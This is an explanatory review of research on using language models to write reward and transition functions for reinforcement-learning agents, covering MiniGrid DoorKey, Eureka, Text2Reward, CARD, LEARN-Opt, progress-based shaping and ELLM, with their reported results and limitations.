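# Using Language-Model Knowledge to Build Reward and Transition Functions for Reinforcement Learning Agents

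## Rewards, transitions and what a language model can know about them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent picks an action, its environment changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Two functions define the problem. The reward function gives the reward for each step, and the transition function gives the environment's next state after each action. Engineers usually write the reward function by hand. The agent usually starts without the transition function and learns what its actions do by trying them.

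Large language models offer another source for reward and transition functions. They are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, which contain many facts about cause and effect, such as that keys open doors, lava burns, and a dropped glass breaks. An agent whose reward or transition function already includes some of these facts has less to discover by trial and error. How many facts can be included, and in what form, depends on what the two functions must contain.

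### The Markov decision process

Researchers write such a problem down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts:

- S, the set of possible states;
- A, the set of possible actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the transition function: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
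- R(s, a, s′), the reward function: the number the agent receives for that step;
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

"Markov" stands for an assumption, that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, whatever happened earlier.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One run of the task, from a starting state to success or a time limit, is an episode. It yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their discounted sum is the return:

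G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for the discount factor γ. It keeps the return finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

An agent can find a good policy with or without a model of its environment. In model-free learning, it acts, observes which actions earned reward, and adjusts. Murphy notes that this can take a great many interactions, which is a serious problem when each one takes a lot of time or money. In model-based learning, the agent has a world model, which approximates T and often R too, and uses it to compute a policy, for example by searching ahead through possible actions. If the problem is small and both functions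 are known exactly, dynamic programming gives the optimal policy without trial and error, by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The main weakness of model-based learning is error in the model, and Cao and colleagues point out that prediction errors accumulate as the agent plans further ahead.

A reward function from a language model can help any agent, but a transition function from one helps only agents that plan or practise in a model of the environment.

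### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey is a concrete example from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for research. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the official documentation page, lists seven actions, numbered 0 to 6: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done. It marks drop and done as unused. The agent observes a patch of 7 × 7 cells, each described by three numbers: object type, colour and state. Because the agent cannot see the whole grid, DoorKey is strictly a partially observed problem, but the vocabulary of MDPs still applies.

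The reward on reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that uses half the allowed steps gets 0.55. The reward is zero on every other step, including those where the agent picks up the key or opens the door.

This is a sparse reward, meaning it is zero for almost all states and actions. A learning algorithm works from differences in reward, and the agent encounters none until it happens to complete the whole chain in the right order. Before that, picking up the key earns the same zero reward as spinning on the spot.

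Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how much this matters by training agents on the same task, with the same reward formula, in a small grid and a larger one. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used model-free algorithm) for 3,000 episodes, with ten random seeds. With no added rewards, the agents succeeded in 99.8% of the last 100 episodes on the 5×5 grid, but in only 2.3% on the 8×8 grid, where they had more space to explore.

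Two of their comparisons suggest that the agents had been missing knowledge about keys and doors. A hand-written reward function with bonuses for the intermediate steps took the 8×8 agents to 100%. Random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states and uses no knowledge of the task, never got them above 1% at any of the three strengths tried. A longer training run or a better-tuned novelty bonus might have done more.

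### What text can supply, and where it would go

The task's mission text is "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Someone who has never seen MiniGrid can read that and know roughly what to do, but could not write a working reward or transition function, because both need details that general knowledge of keys and doors doesn't include.

| Piece of knowledge | Does general text supply it? | Use in the reward function | Use in the transition function |
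|---|---|---|---|
| A key opens a locked door | Yes | A reason to pay for holding the key | The rule that toggling the door while carrying the key unlocks it |
| The key comes before the door | Yes | The order of the bonuses | Nothing extra; it follows from the unlocking rule |
| Key and door match in colour | A fair guess | A bonus for the right key only | A condition in the unlocking rule |
| Pick up is action 3, toggle is action 5 | No | Any bonus tied to an action | Every rule that mentions an action |
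| How large a bonus should be | No | The number itself | No use |
| Where key, door and goal are in this episode | No | Any bonus for getting closer | Which moves a wall blocks; what lies out of view |

The colour rule comes from the description of MiniGrid in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019). Anyone who has played video games would guess this convention, but a different game could easily break it.

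A reward program that gives a bonus for action 4 instead of action 5 rewards the wrong behaviour, so the action numbers must be correct. The line between general and specific knowledge is also blurred here. MiniGrid's documentation is public, so a language model's training data may have included its numbering, but it may also have included many other numbering schemes. For a new or private environment, somebody has to put the numbers in the prompt.

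The same difficulty arises in the transition function, at a finer level of detail. MiniGrid stores a door's state as 0 for open, 1 for closed and 2 for locked. "The key unlocks the door" doesn't specify whether the door is then open or merely closed, so a program that changes 2 to 1 and one that changes 2 to 0 both fit the sentence, though at most one fits the game. Descriptions of movement can leave out similar details. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) lists the agent's orientation among the things that make MiniGrid's transitions challenging, because the agent has to turn before it can go left.

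Bonus sizes are harder still, since the right size depends on the rest of the reward function and on γ. A bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key can add more to the return than reaching the goal does, even though the goal reward can be as high as 1. Suppose that an episode may last 100 steps, that γ is 0.99, and that the agent gets the key at step 10 and reaches the goal at step 80. The goal reward is then 0.28, which adds about 0.13 to the return after discounting, while the key bonus adds about 0.18. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping, and except in certain forms it can change which policy is optimal.

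No text could contain the layout, because most MiniGrid environments are procedurally generated, meaning that a program creates a new room for every episode (*Rank the Episodes*, 2021). The agent has to get the layout from its observations. A reward or transition function can use the layout only if the layout is among its inputs.

Wang and colleagues found the first two gaps in practice. Their generated reward functions had faults that included wrong action numbers and badly sized bonuses.

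### Two earlier systems

Researchers were giving agents knowledge from text before today's language models existed. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes an agent, first presented in 2011, that played the strategy game Civilization II with the help of its official manual, which has 2,083 sentences. At every step, the agent ran 500 short simulated games from the current position. For each possible action, a neural network picked the most relevant manual sentence, sorted its words into those describing actions, those describing states and the rest, and estimated the action's value from the sentence and the game together. The scores of the simulated games trained the network on all three tasks at once. Apart from some overlap between words in the manual and labels in the game, the network had to learn what words meant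 from those scores, for instance that "river" goes with map squares that have a river. The agent won 65.4% of full games against the built-in opponent, compared with 31.5% for the best version without text. (The win rates published in 2011 were too high, because a bug made losing games crash more often.) In games cut off after 100 steps, the figures were 53.7% and 26.1%. A version given the manual with its words shuffled won 40.3% of those shorter games, so only about half of the gain came from the manual's content; the rest presumably came from the larger network. The manual influenced only the agent's estimates of how good each action was, while the reward was the game's own score and the game program computed the next state.

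RLang can express knowledge about both functions, but a person has to write it. In *RLang*, first posted in 2022, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023) present a formal language for telling an agent about any part of its decision process. Earlier languages of this kind each covered a single part, such as the policy. A declaration called an Effect holds knowledge about transitions and rewards. In one of their examples, if the agent's x-position is at least 1 and it moves left, its x-position falls by 1 and it receives a reward of −0.1. The change of position is part of T, and the −0.1 is part of R. Programs may be incomplete. Where no declaration applies, the system returns "unknown" and the agent learns the rest from experience. DoorKey's unlocking rule would fit in a few lines of RLang, if the writer knew which numbers in the state stood for the door and the key. Rodriguez-Sanchez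 and colleagues grant that natural language would be more intuitive. But sentences must first be grounded, or converted into statements about the actual variables of the task, and most methods of the time could ground only limited kinds of sentence, such as commands.

### What pretrained language models changed

A pretrained language model has much of what those two systems lacked. Cao and colleagues write that such models have broad world knowledge from their training data, can use examples and facts in the prompt without retraining, and can follow instructions for tasks they were not trained on. The Civilization agent had to learn how words related to the map by playing simulated games, whereas a pretrained model starts with usable word meanings. It can also write code, so once the prompt describes the relevant variables, it can turn "you need the key first" into a condition on them, a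 job that RLang left to a person.

Pretraining gives a language model general information about doors, for example, but does not ensure that it can accurately predict how a door in a particular environment will behave. Murphy, writing in late 2025, judges that prompting a pretrained model for the next state rarely works without further training for that task.

These methods differ first in which of the two functions the language model supplies, and that choice affects how mistakes can be detected. If a generated transition function predicts that a door will be closed after unlocking, but the real door stands open, a single real attempt exposes the error because the agent observes the true next state after every action. A generated reward function can't be checked this way at each step, because DoorKey doesn't provide a correct reward for picking up the key to compare against. The only test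 is whether agents trained on the generated reward reach the goal, and each test requires a training run.

They also differ in when they use the language model. It can write a function once, as code that then runs without it, or it can answer a query at every step, judging what the agent has just done or predicting what comes next. Murphy calls querying at every step very slow for transition functions and expects code to run much faster and perhaps be easier to interpret. Even in a toy task such as DoorKey, a query at every step would mean 300,000 calls to the language model if each of 3,000 episodes ran for 100 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues needed between one and four calls to produce a reward function in code. As a compromise, some systems collect a language model's judgements on a stored batch of experience and train a small, fast network to imitate them. Querying at every step is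 more flexible than using code, because a language model can take in a description of a situation that nobody foresaw, while code can respond only to the variables and cases that its writer provided for.

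## Reward functions written as program code

When a language model writes a reward function as code, a person can read and correct it. Most research on this idea comes from robotics, where engineers have long built rewards from distances, angles and contacts. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

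### From a task description to a trained policy

Most of these systems follow the same loop:

1. A person describes the task in a sentence or two and gives the language model the environment's interface, meaning the names and types of the variables that a reward function may read.
2. The language model writes a reward function, usually in Python.
3. A script runs the code to catch errors that would crash it, and a standard algorithm such as PPO then trains a policy on the reward.
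4. A person or a script records how the policy behaved.
5. The record goes into a new prompt, and the language model revises the code.

For DoorKey, the interface might list whether the agent holds the key, whether the door is locked, whether the agent is on the goal square, and the step count. A language model could return a function like this:

```python
def compute_reward(prev, now):
    parts = {
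        "key":    0.1 if now.has_key and not prev.has_key else 0.0,
        "unlock": 0.2 if prev.door_locked and not now.door_locked else 0.0,
        "goal":   (1 - 0.9 * now.steps / now.max_steps) if now.at_goal else 0.0,
    }
    return sum(parts.values()), parts
```

The function compares the states before and after each step. It gives 0.1 for picking up the key, 0.2 for unlocking the door, and MiniGrid's own reward for reaching the goal. It also returns the three parts separately, so anyone revising the function can see which ones the agent received. An agent that could drop the key could exploit the function by picking it up repeatedly, collecting 0.1 each time.

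A reward program can use a variable such as `has_key` only if somebody has written code to compute it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, identifies this dependence as the main weakness of reward programs. They work well when a task breaks down into explicit subgoals and the environment exposes the relevant quantities, but much of the difficulty then lies in choosing those quantities and measuring them reliably. If the variables miss something important, even an exact program can reward the wrong behaviour.

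### Language to Rewards and Text2Reward

One of the earliest systems left the language model very little to write. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, fixed the form of the reward in advance:

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ is the gap between some feature of the robot's motion and a target ψᵢ. For body height, r is the current height minus the desired height. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is the weight of that penalty. The researchers wrote the list of terms, and GPT-4 chose the targets and weights. It used a template to describe the motion in words, then responded to a second prompt with code that set the numbers to match. Yu and colleagues split the job because GPT-4 often failed on tasks that needed complex reasoning when it had to write the reward directly.

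Yu and colleagues did not train a policy either. At every control step, a planner used a physics simulator to find a sequence of actions with a high total reward and sent the first action to the robot. A user could therefore see the effect of an instruction immediately and correct the robot's behavior in words. On 17 simulated tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a dexterous hand, the system reliably handled 90%, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 wrote programs that called ready-made skills. They also ran the system on a real arm.

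The numerical values in the reward code remained a weak point. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) describes a case in which the language model set a robot's torso height for a moonwalk at 0.3 metres. When asked about this figure, the model responded that it was arbitrary and should depend on the robot's design.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) drops the template and lets GPT-4 write free-form code. The prompt describes the environment as Python classes, with a comment for each variable, and lists useful library functions. It can also include one worked example, the reward code for the most similar task in a stored collection. The reward is dense, meaning it gives some signal at nearly every step, and its formula can change between stages of the task. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message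 and tries to fix the code.

Xie and colleagues tested this on 17 manipulation tasks from two simulated benchmarks, ManiSkill2 and Meta-World. On 13 of them, the resulting policies matched or beat those trained on the benchmark's expert-written reward, in both success rate and learning speed. The comparison favoured the expert rewards, because Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for them. They also taught two simulated walking robots six new movements, such as a backflip, with success rates of 94% to 100%. Those movements had no expert reward or automatic success test, so they judged success themselves from videos.

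Human feedback is optional in Text2Reward. After a training run, a user watches videos of the policy and writes a comment, and GPT-4 revises the reward code. When a four-legged robot was told to lie down, the first policy didn't control which way up its torso ended, and one comment specifying the orientation fixed this. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the initial code was written with a worked example in the prompt. Code written without an example improved much less. Policies for picking up and stacking cubes also worked on a real arm, but the researchers needed an image segmentation model and a depth camera to estimate the cube positions, which the simulator had provided directly.

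### Eureka

In Text2Reward, a person looks at the policy and says what is wrong. Eureka replaces this person with a score and a search. Ma and colleagues state the problem as finding the reward function R that maximises

F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that results from training on R, and F, the fitness function, is a task metric that scores the policy. The algorithm works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short task description and the environment's source code, without any reward code. A script first cuts the source down to the parts that define the state and action variables. The prompt includes general tips on writing rewards, but no template and no examples.
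2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO trains a separate policy on each working function. Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors, makes this many training runs affordable.
4. F scores the policies, and the reward function behind the best one goes through to the next round.
5. A script writes a "reward reflection", a text that lists the value of every reward component, and of F, at several points during training.
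6. GPT-4 receives the best function with its reflection and writes 16 new versions, in which it may change a constant, rewrite a formula or add a component.

A run lasts five rounds and keeps the best function from any of them. In five runs per task, Ma and colleagues generated up to 400 candidate reward functions. The reflection is needed because F by itself gives only an overall score. If the component values show that one term barely changed during training, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace that term and leave the others alone.

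The tests of Eureka covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including 20 tasks for a pair of dexterous hands. The baselines were the benchmarks' own reward functions, written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, and PPO ran with settings tuned for those human rewards. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the results section, however, the claim is that it matched or exceeded them on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks and all nine others. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure appears to count ties as wins.

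The researchers ran three ablations, removing or replacing one part of the system each time to measure its contribution. When they replaced the written reflection with only the values of F as feedback, the average normalised score on the nine tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Drawing 32 functions in a single round gave worse results than two rounds of 16, so revision helped even with the same total number of draws. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered performance, but the generated rewards still matched or outperformed the human ones on most of the nine tasks.

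Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, a skill for which the benchmarks had no reward. They first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training it on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The final policy spun the pen many times in a row. Neither the first-stage policy nor a policy trained on spinning from scratch could complete one cycle.

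All of this took place in simulation, and a policy that works there can fail on a real robot whose friction, weight or motors differ from the simulated ones. Engineers usually respond with domain randomisation, which varies such properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of them. *DrEureka* (2024) extends the method by having the language model design the ranges as well as the reward function. Its main tests on real robots compare the results with two existing human-designed configurations. It also adds a task with no earlier configuration to copy, in which a four-legged robot has to balance and walk on a yoga ball for as long as possible.

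### Search or knowledge?

Eureka needs F to choose between candidate reward functions, and a person has to write F for each task. For the two-handed tasks, F is a simple test that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. This test is much easier to write than a full reward function, but a person still has to define success before the language model starts. The language model then proposes reward functions, and Eureka uses up to 400 training runs to find which ones work. The human designers probably also went through several drafts, but nobody knows how many.

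Some evidence points to real knowledge in the language model. Text2Reward matched expert rewards on most of its tasks without using a metric to compare candidates. In Eureka, the first 16 functions did better than 16 from a version of Language to Rewards that Ma and colleagues had given components of the human-written rewards. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, since both of Eureka's benchmarks were released around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends. A weaker language model did worse with the same search.

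Eureka's first-round functions were on average worse than the human ones, and overtook them only after several rounds of selection and revision. Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the human reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt, and got better results than either Eureka or the human reward alone on every task they tried. They suggest that human designers know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. A search that starts from the human reward and keeps only higher-scoring changes is likely to improve on that reward, regardless of who proposes the changes.

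*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that tries to remove the need for a human-provided metric. It receives a plain-language description of the environment and a task objective. The language model writes eight candidate reward functions per round, as well as three small evaluation programs, each with its own measure of success and method of ranking candidates. The three programs vote on the best policy, and the language model revises the winning reward function over five iterations.

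Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, using gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap language model. They then retrained agents on each resulting reward function with four new random seeds and scored the agents with metrics they had written themselves.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, mean of 10 | Eureka, best of 10 | LEARN-Opt, mean of 10 | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 |
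|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

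On every task, the average run of each system produced a worse reward function than the simulator's default. The best of ten runs beat the default on four of five tasks for each system, though several of these differences are within the margin of error. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that automated reward design needs many runs. However, they used the human metric to choose the best run, on the same seeds they report, so the "best" scores are somewhat inflated and LEARN-Opt's successes still depend on a human definition of success. People also prepared LEARN-Opt's plain-language descriptions, partly by reading the environments' source code.

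Cardenoso and Caarls also isolated the value of the metric by putting their own metrics back into LEARN-Opt's selection step. The average speed on the Ant task rose from 5.30 to 7.01, almost the default's 7.04, and the spread between runs shrank to about a sixth. The average distance on the Quadcopter task fell from 0.75 to 0.46, but the average on Cartpole got worse.

These results suggest that the language model's knowledge is enough to produce a plausible program built on sensible variables, and sometimes a very good one on the first attempt. On harder tasks, much of the advantage over human-written rewards seems to come from testing many such programs against a human-written metric. A clean test of this would give the same number of training runs to a program generator with no pretrained knowledge, or to a human expert. Eureka's three ablations don't settle the question, because a language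 model writes the code in all of them.

### Fitting the numbers by ranking

Eureka's search determines what the reward function should measure and how much each part should count at the same time. Zeng and colleagues separate these choices by having the language model write the function once, with every number as an adjustable parameter. A statistical procedure then fits the parameters while the agent trains.

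At regular intervals, the procedure collects up to ten rollouts, some from the current policy and some from earlier experience. The reward function ranks them by the return it gives them. The language model ranks them too, from a text that lists the values of the reward features at the last step. Each disagreement is a pair of rollouts that the two rankings place in opposite orders. The procedure looks for parameters under which the language model's preferences become more probable, using a standard formula for the probability that rollout τᵢ beats τⱼ:

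P(τᵢ ≻ τⱼ) = exp(βR(τᵢ)) ÷ [exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ))]

Here R(τ) is the total reward of a rollout, and β sets how much weight the ranking gets. Because the formula is probabilistic, an occasional wrong ranking has little effect. If the rankings agree but the policy still fails, the language model picks a parameter to raise or lower, and the procedure calculates the amount. Failure is judged by a success-rate threshold, so this method also relies on a human success test.

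Zeng and colleagues compared the same reward functions with fitted and fixed numbers on six ManiSkill2 tasks. With fixed numbers, success rates were near zero for picking up a cube and inserting a peg, and fitting brought both close to the expert reward's results. On a chair-pushing task, fitting raised the peak success rate from 61% to 84%, compared with 35% for the expert reward. For cube picking, the weight on approaching the cube grew first, and the weights on gripping and carrying it grew later, once the agent had begun to do those things. Part of the gain may therefore come from changing the reward during training rather than from finding one correct set of numbers.

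They also compare their method with Eureka on three other tasks. Their method reached 100% on opening a cabinet, 100% on opening a door and 95% on opening a pair of scissors, while Eureka scored 100%, 0% and 0.2%. But their version of Eureka trained each policy for only five epochs (short rounds of training) before scoring it, and they say these tasks often need hundreds or thousands of epochs before the success rate changes. Almost every candidate scored zero, so F gave almost no basis for choosing among them. The method's summaries cover only the final step, so it can't judge tasks such as walking in an S shape, where the path matters.

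### Rejecting bad rewards before training

Training takes the most compute in the loop, so CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, screens out poor reward functions beforehand. It tests each revised function on old rollouts, some successful and some failed, to check that the successes receive more reward. Sun and colleagues compare the average reward per step, because an episode usually ends at success and a long failure could otherwise collect more in total. In DoorKey, a failed run that earns 0.02 on each of 100 steps totals 2, while a successful run of 30 steps that totals 1.3 has a higher average, at about 0.043 per step.

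If the new function ranks successful rollouts above failed ones often enough (the threshold is 0.8), CARD trains a policy on it. Otherwise, CARD skips training and sends the language model the rate of ordering errors, with details of two example rollouts. After a training run, it sends training curves for each reward component and step-by-step data from the highest- and lowest-return rollouts. The language model writes one function and revises it twice, so CARD needs at most three training runs. It also needs a success or failure label for every rollout, but no score for comparing policies.

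Sun and colleagues report that CARD did at least as well as Language to Rewards, Text2Reward and Eureka on 12 tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2. It matched or beat the expert reward on ten tasks, clearly beating it on three. It used about 14,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. A third round of revision helped on two difficult tasks but made performance considerably worse on two others, presumably because the language model altered code that already worked. Eureka avoids this by keeping the best function from all its rounds. CARD's code crashed in 12% of cases, compared with 17% for Eureka and 48% for Text2Reward, although Xie and colleagues had reported a rate of 10% for Text2Reward before repairs.

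### A simple reward for each subtask

A robot that has to move an object needs to reach it, grip it, carry it and let go. A single reward formula for all of these steps is hard to get right, which is partly why the earlier systems needed so much feedback. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have the language model write three simpler pieces in one exchange: a list of subtasks, a function that identifies the agent's current subtask from the state, and a progress measure from 0 to 1 for each subtask, such as the share of the distance covered. Overall progress Φ(s) is the number of completed subtasks plus the progress on the current one.

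The reward is the change in progress, with a bonus for success:

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus if s′ meets the success condition

In DoorKey, Φ might be 0 at the start, 1 with the key in hand and 2 after the door is unlocked. An agent gains progress by picking up the key and loses the same amount if it drops the key, which closes the loophole in the earlier function. This way of adding intermediate rewards, called potential-based shaping, in theory leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The policy also receives the name of the current subtask, such as "grasp object", encoded as a list of numbers.

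Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on ten Meta-World and five ManiSkill tasks, with five random seeds each. On nearly all the tasks, the method learned faster and succeeded more often than Text2Reward, the expert rewards and a planning method called ELLM. On two of the hardest, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it reached nearly 100% success while the others stayed below 15%. ELLM comes from text-based environments, so they had to adapt it to robots. They did not compare their method with Eureka, so it is unclear whether breaking up the task works better than a large search or only takes less computation.

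In their ablations, the form of the reward mattered more than the subtask names. Agents without the names learned more slowly but still did better than agents trained with Text2Reward, and adding the names to the expert's reward made little difference. When the researchers rewarded agents with Φ itself at every step instead of the change in Φ, the total reward kept rising during training while the success rate rose and then fell. Under such a reward, an agent can accumulate a high total by staying close to the goal without finishing.

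The generated code can still be faulty. In the paper's sample program for moving an object, progress climbs towards 3 while the robot carries the object to its goal, then drops to 1 on arrival. This drop produces a shaping penalty of about 2 at the moment of success. The program also divides the current distance by a "starting" distance that it recalculates at every step, so the progress measure for reaching the object stays at zero until the object moves. Potential-based shaping should keep such mistakes from changing which policy is best, but they can make that policy harder to learn.

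## Rewards taken from a language model's judgements

A reward program can measure only what its variables record. A negotiation simulator, for example, has no variable for whether the agent was polite, and some games report events only as text. Several research groups have therefore asked language models to judge an agent's behaviour instead of writing a program. The language model reads a description of what the agent did, or of the situation it faces, and outputs a verdict, a list of goals or a preference. A simple rule then turns that output into a number.

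### One verdict per episode

The most direct method is to ask the language model whether the agent did what the user wanted. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, built a prompt from four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective, a record of the episode, and a question asking whether the recorded behaviour meets the objective. The user can state the objective in words or give a few labelled examples. GPT-3 answered, and a hand-written script turned a yes into a reward of 1 and a no into 0.

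They tried this on three kinds of task. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a way to split a sum of money and the agent accepts or rejects it. If the agent rejects it, both get nothing. The user's objective was a rule such as "reject anything below 30%", but the prompt contained only examples of good and bad decisions. In four matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the objective was a well-known concept such as equality, and the prompt contained no examples. In DealOrNoDeal, a negotiation over books, hats and balls that can last 100 steps, the agent had to learn a style such as "stubborn" from three example negotiations with short explanations.

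| Task | Correct labels: GPT-3 | Correct labels: baseline | Agent accuracy: GPT-3's reward | Agent accuracy: baseline's reward | Agent accuracy: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

The baseline was a small model trained on the same examples or, in the matrix games, GPT-3 without the objective in its prompt. In DealOrNoDeal, the small model needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3. Much of GPT-3's labelling accuracy came from the explanations given with the examples. With a single example in the Ultimatum Game, removing the explanation lowered accuracy by about 32% on average.

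Labelling accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well an agent will learn. In the matrix games, the agents did better than the labels because an agent has to find only one correct outcome, even if GPT-3 missed another. With the "versatile" negotiating style, the agent did worse than the labels. The small model labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, but it answered no 96% of the time. Around 70% of the negotiations were not versatile, so a judge that always answered no would be right about 70% of the time, but the agent would learn nothing from it because every episode would earn zero reward.

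Kwon and colleagues needed exactly defined objectives to measure accuracy. "Competitive", for example, meant that the agent finished with more points than its partner, which a one-line reward program could check. In a pilot study closer to the method's real purpose, ten people chose their own negotiating styles, including "polite" and "considerate", and labelled three examples each. They rated agents trained on their labels 3.72 out of 5 on average for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the reversed labels. The sample was small, though, and an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak comparison.

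A single verdict per episode is also a sparse reward, like DoorKey's built-in one. This method makes an objective easier to state but doesn't help the agent reach it.

### Goals for the current state

ELLM, which Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline for their robot tasks, gives rewards along the way. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, designed it for agents that have to explore without any reward from the environment:

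1. A captioner, a program that describes the state in words, lists what the agent can see, what it is carrying, and whether it is hungry or hurt.
2. The language model reads this description and a list of valid verbs, then suggests goals such as "chop tree" or "attack cow".
3. A script removes any goal that the agent has already reached in this episode.
4. After the agent acts, a second captioner describes what it did.
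5. SentenceBERT, a small language model that turns sentences into vectors, compares this description with each goal.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) ÷ (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

In this formula, c is the description of the agent's action, g is a goal, and E gives the vector for a piece of text. The reward is the highest similarity between c and any suggested goal if that similarity exceeds a threshold T, and zero otherwise. If the agent chops a tree and "chop tree" is a suggested goal, the two texts are identical and the agent earns 1. When the description and a goal express the same thing in different words, the threshold determines whether the agent is rewarded.

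Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. They replaced the game's all-purpose "do" action with specific verb-noun pairs, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsensical ones such as "drink furnace". They also made fighting and building slightly easier. With suggestions from Codex, OpenAI's language model for code, agents learned to unlock about six achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and agents with a hand-coded reward for every sensible goal unlocked nine.

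Codex's suggestions were sensible and possible in 64.9% of cases. Another 13.6% did not fit the situation, such as making a crafting table without wood, 16.4% made no sense, and 5% were impossible in the game. Agents earned no reward for most of the badly timed and impossible goals, because they couldn't achieve them. But they could earn rewards for senseless goals, which accounted for 32.4% of all rewards. For example, an agent could "mine grass" by trying to do so in front of some grass.

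Some of the knowledge came from the researchers' prompt. Its two worked examples contained seven goals, which covered six of the ten sensible goals agents were rewarded for. When Du and colleagues switched to a prompt with only two example goals, the share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, yet the agents unlocked about as many achievements as before. Agents can apparently tolerate many foolish suggestions. Missing suggestions do more harm. Codex never proposed making a wooden pickaxe, for example, so the agents had no incentive to make one.

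Exploring with ELLM also helped with later tasks. On seven Crafter tasks with their own rewards, new agents replaced half of their random exploratory actions with actions from a policy already trained with ELLM. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven. Continuing to train the ELLM-trained policy worked poorly, probably because the new rewards were much rarer and the agents unlearned their earlier skills.

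ELLM was also tested in Housekeep, a simulated home where a robot puts misplaced objects away. A version of GPT-3 judged, yes or no, whether each object belonged in each place. It correctly rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places but recognised only 50% to 88% of the right ones, depending on the room. Before any training on the true reward, ELLM agents put more objects in the right place than the baselines did in three of four rooms. They did best in the two rooms where GPT-3 recognised the right places most accurately.

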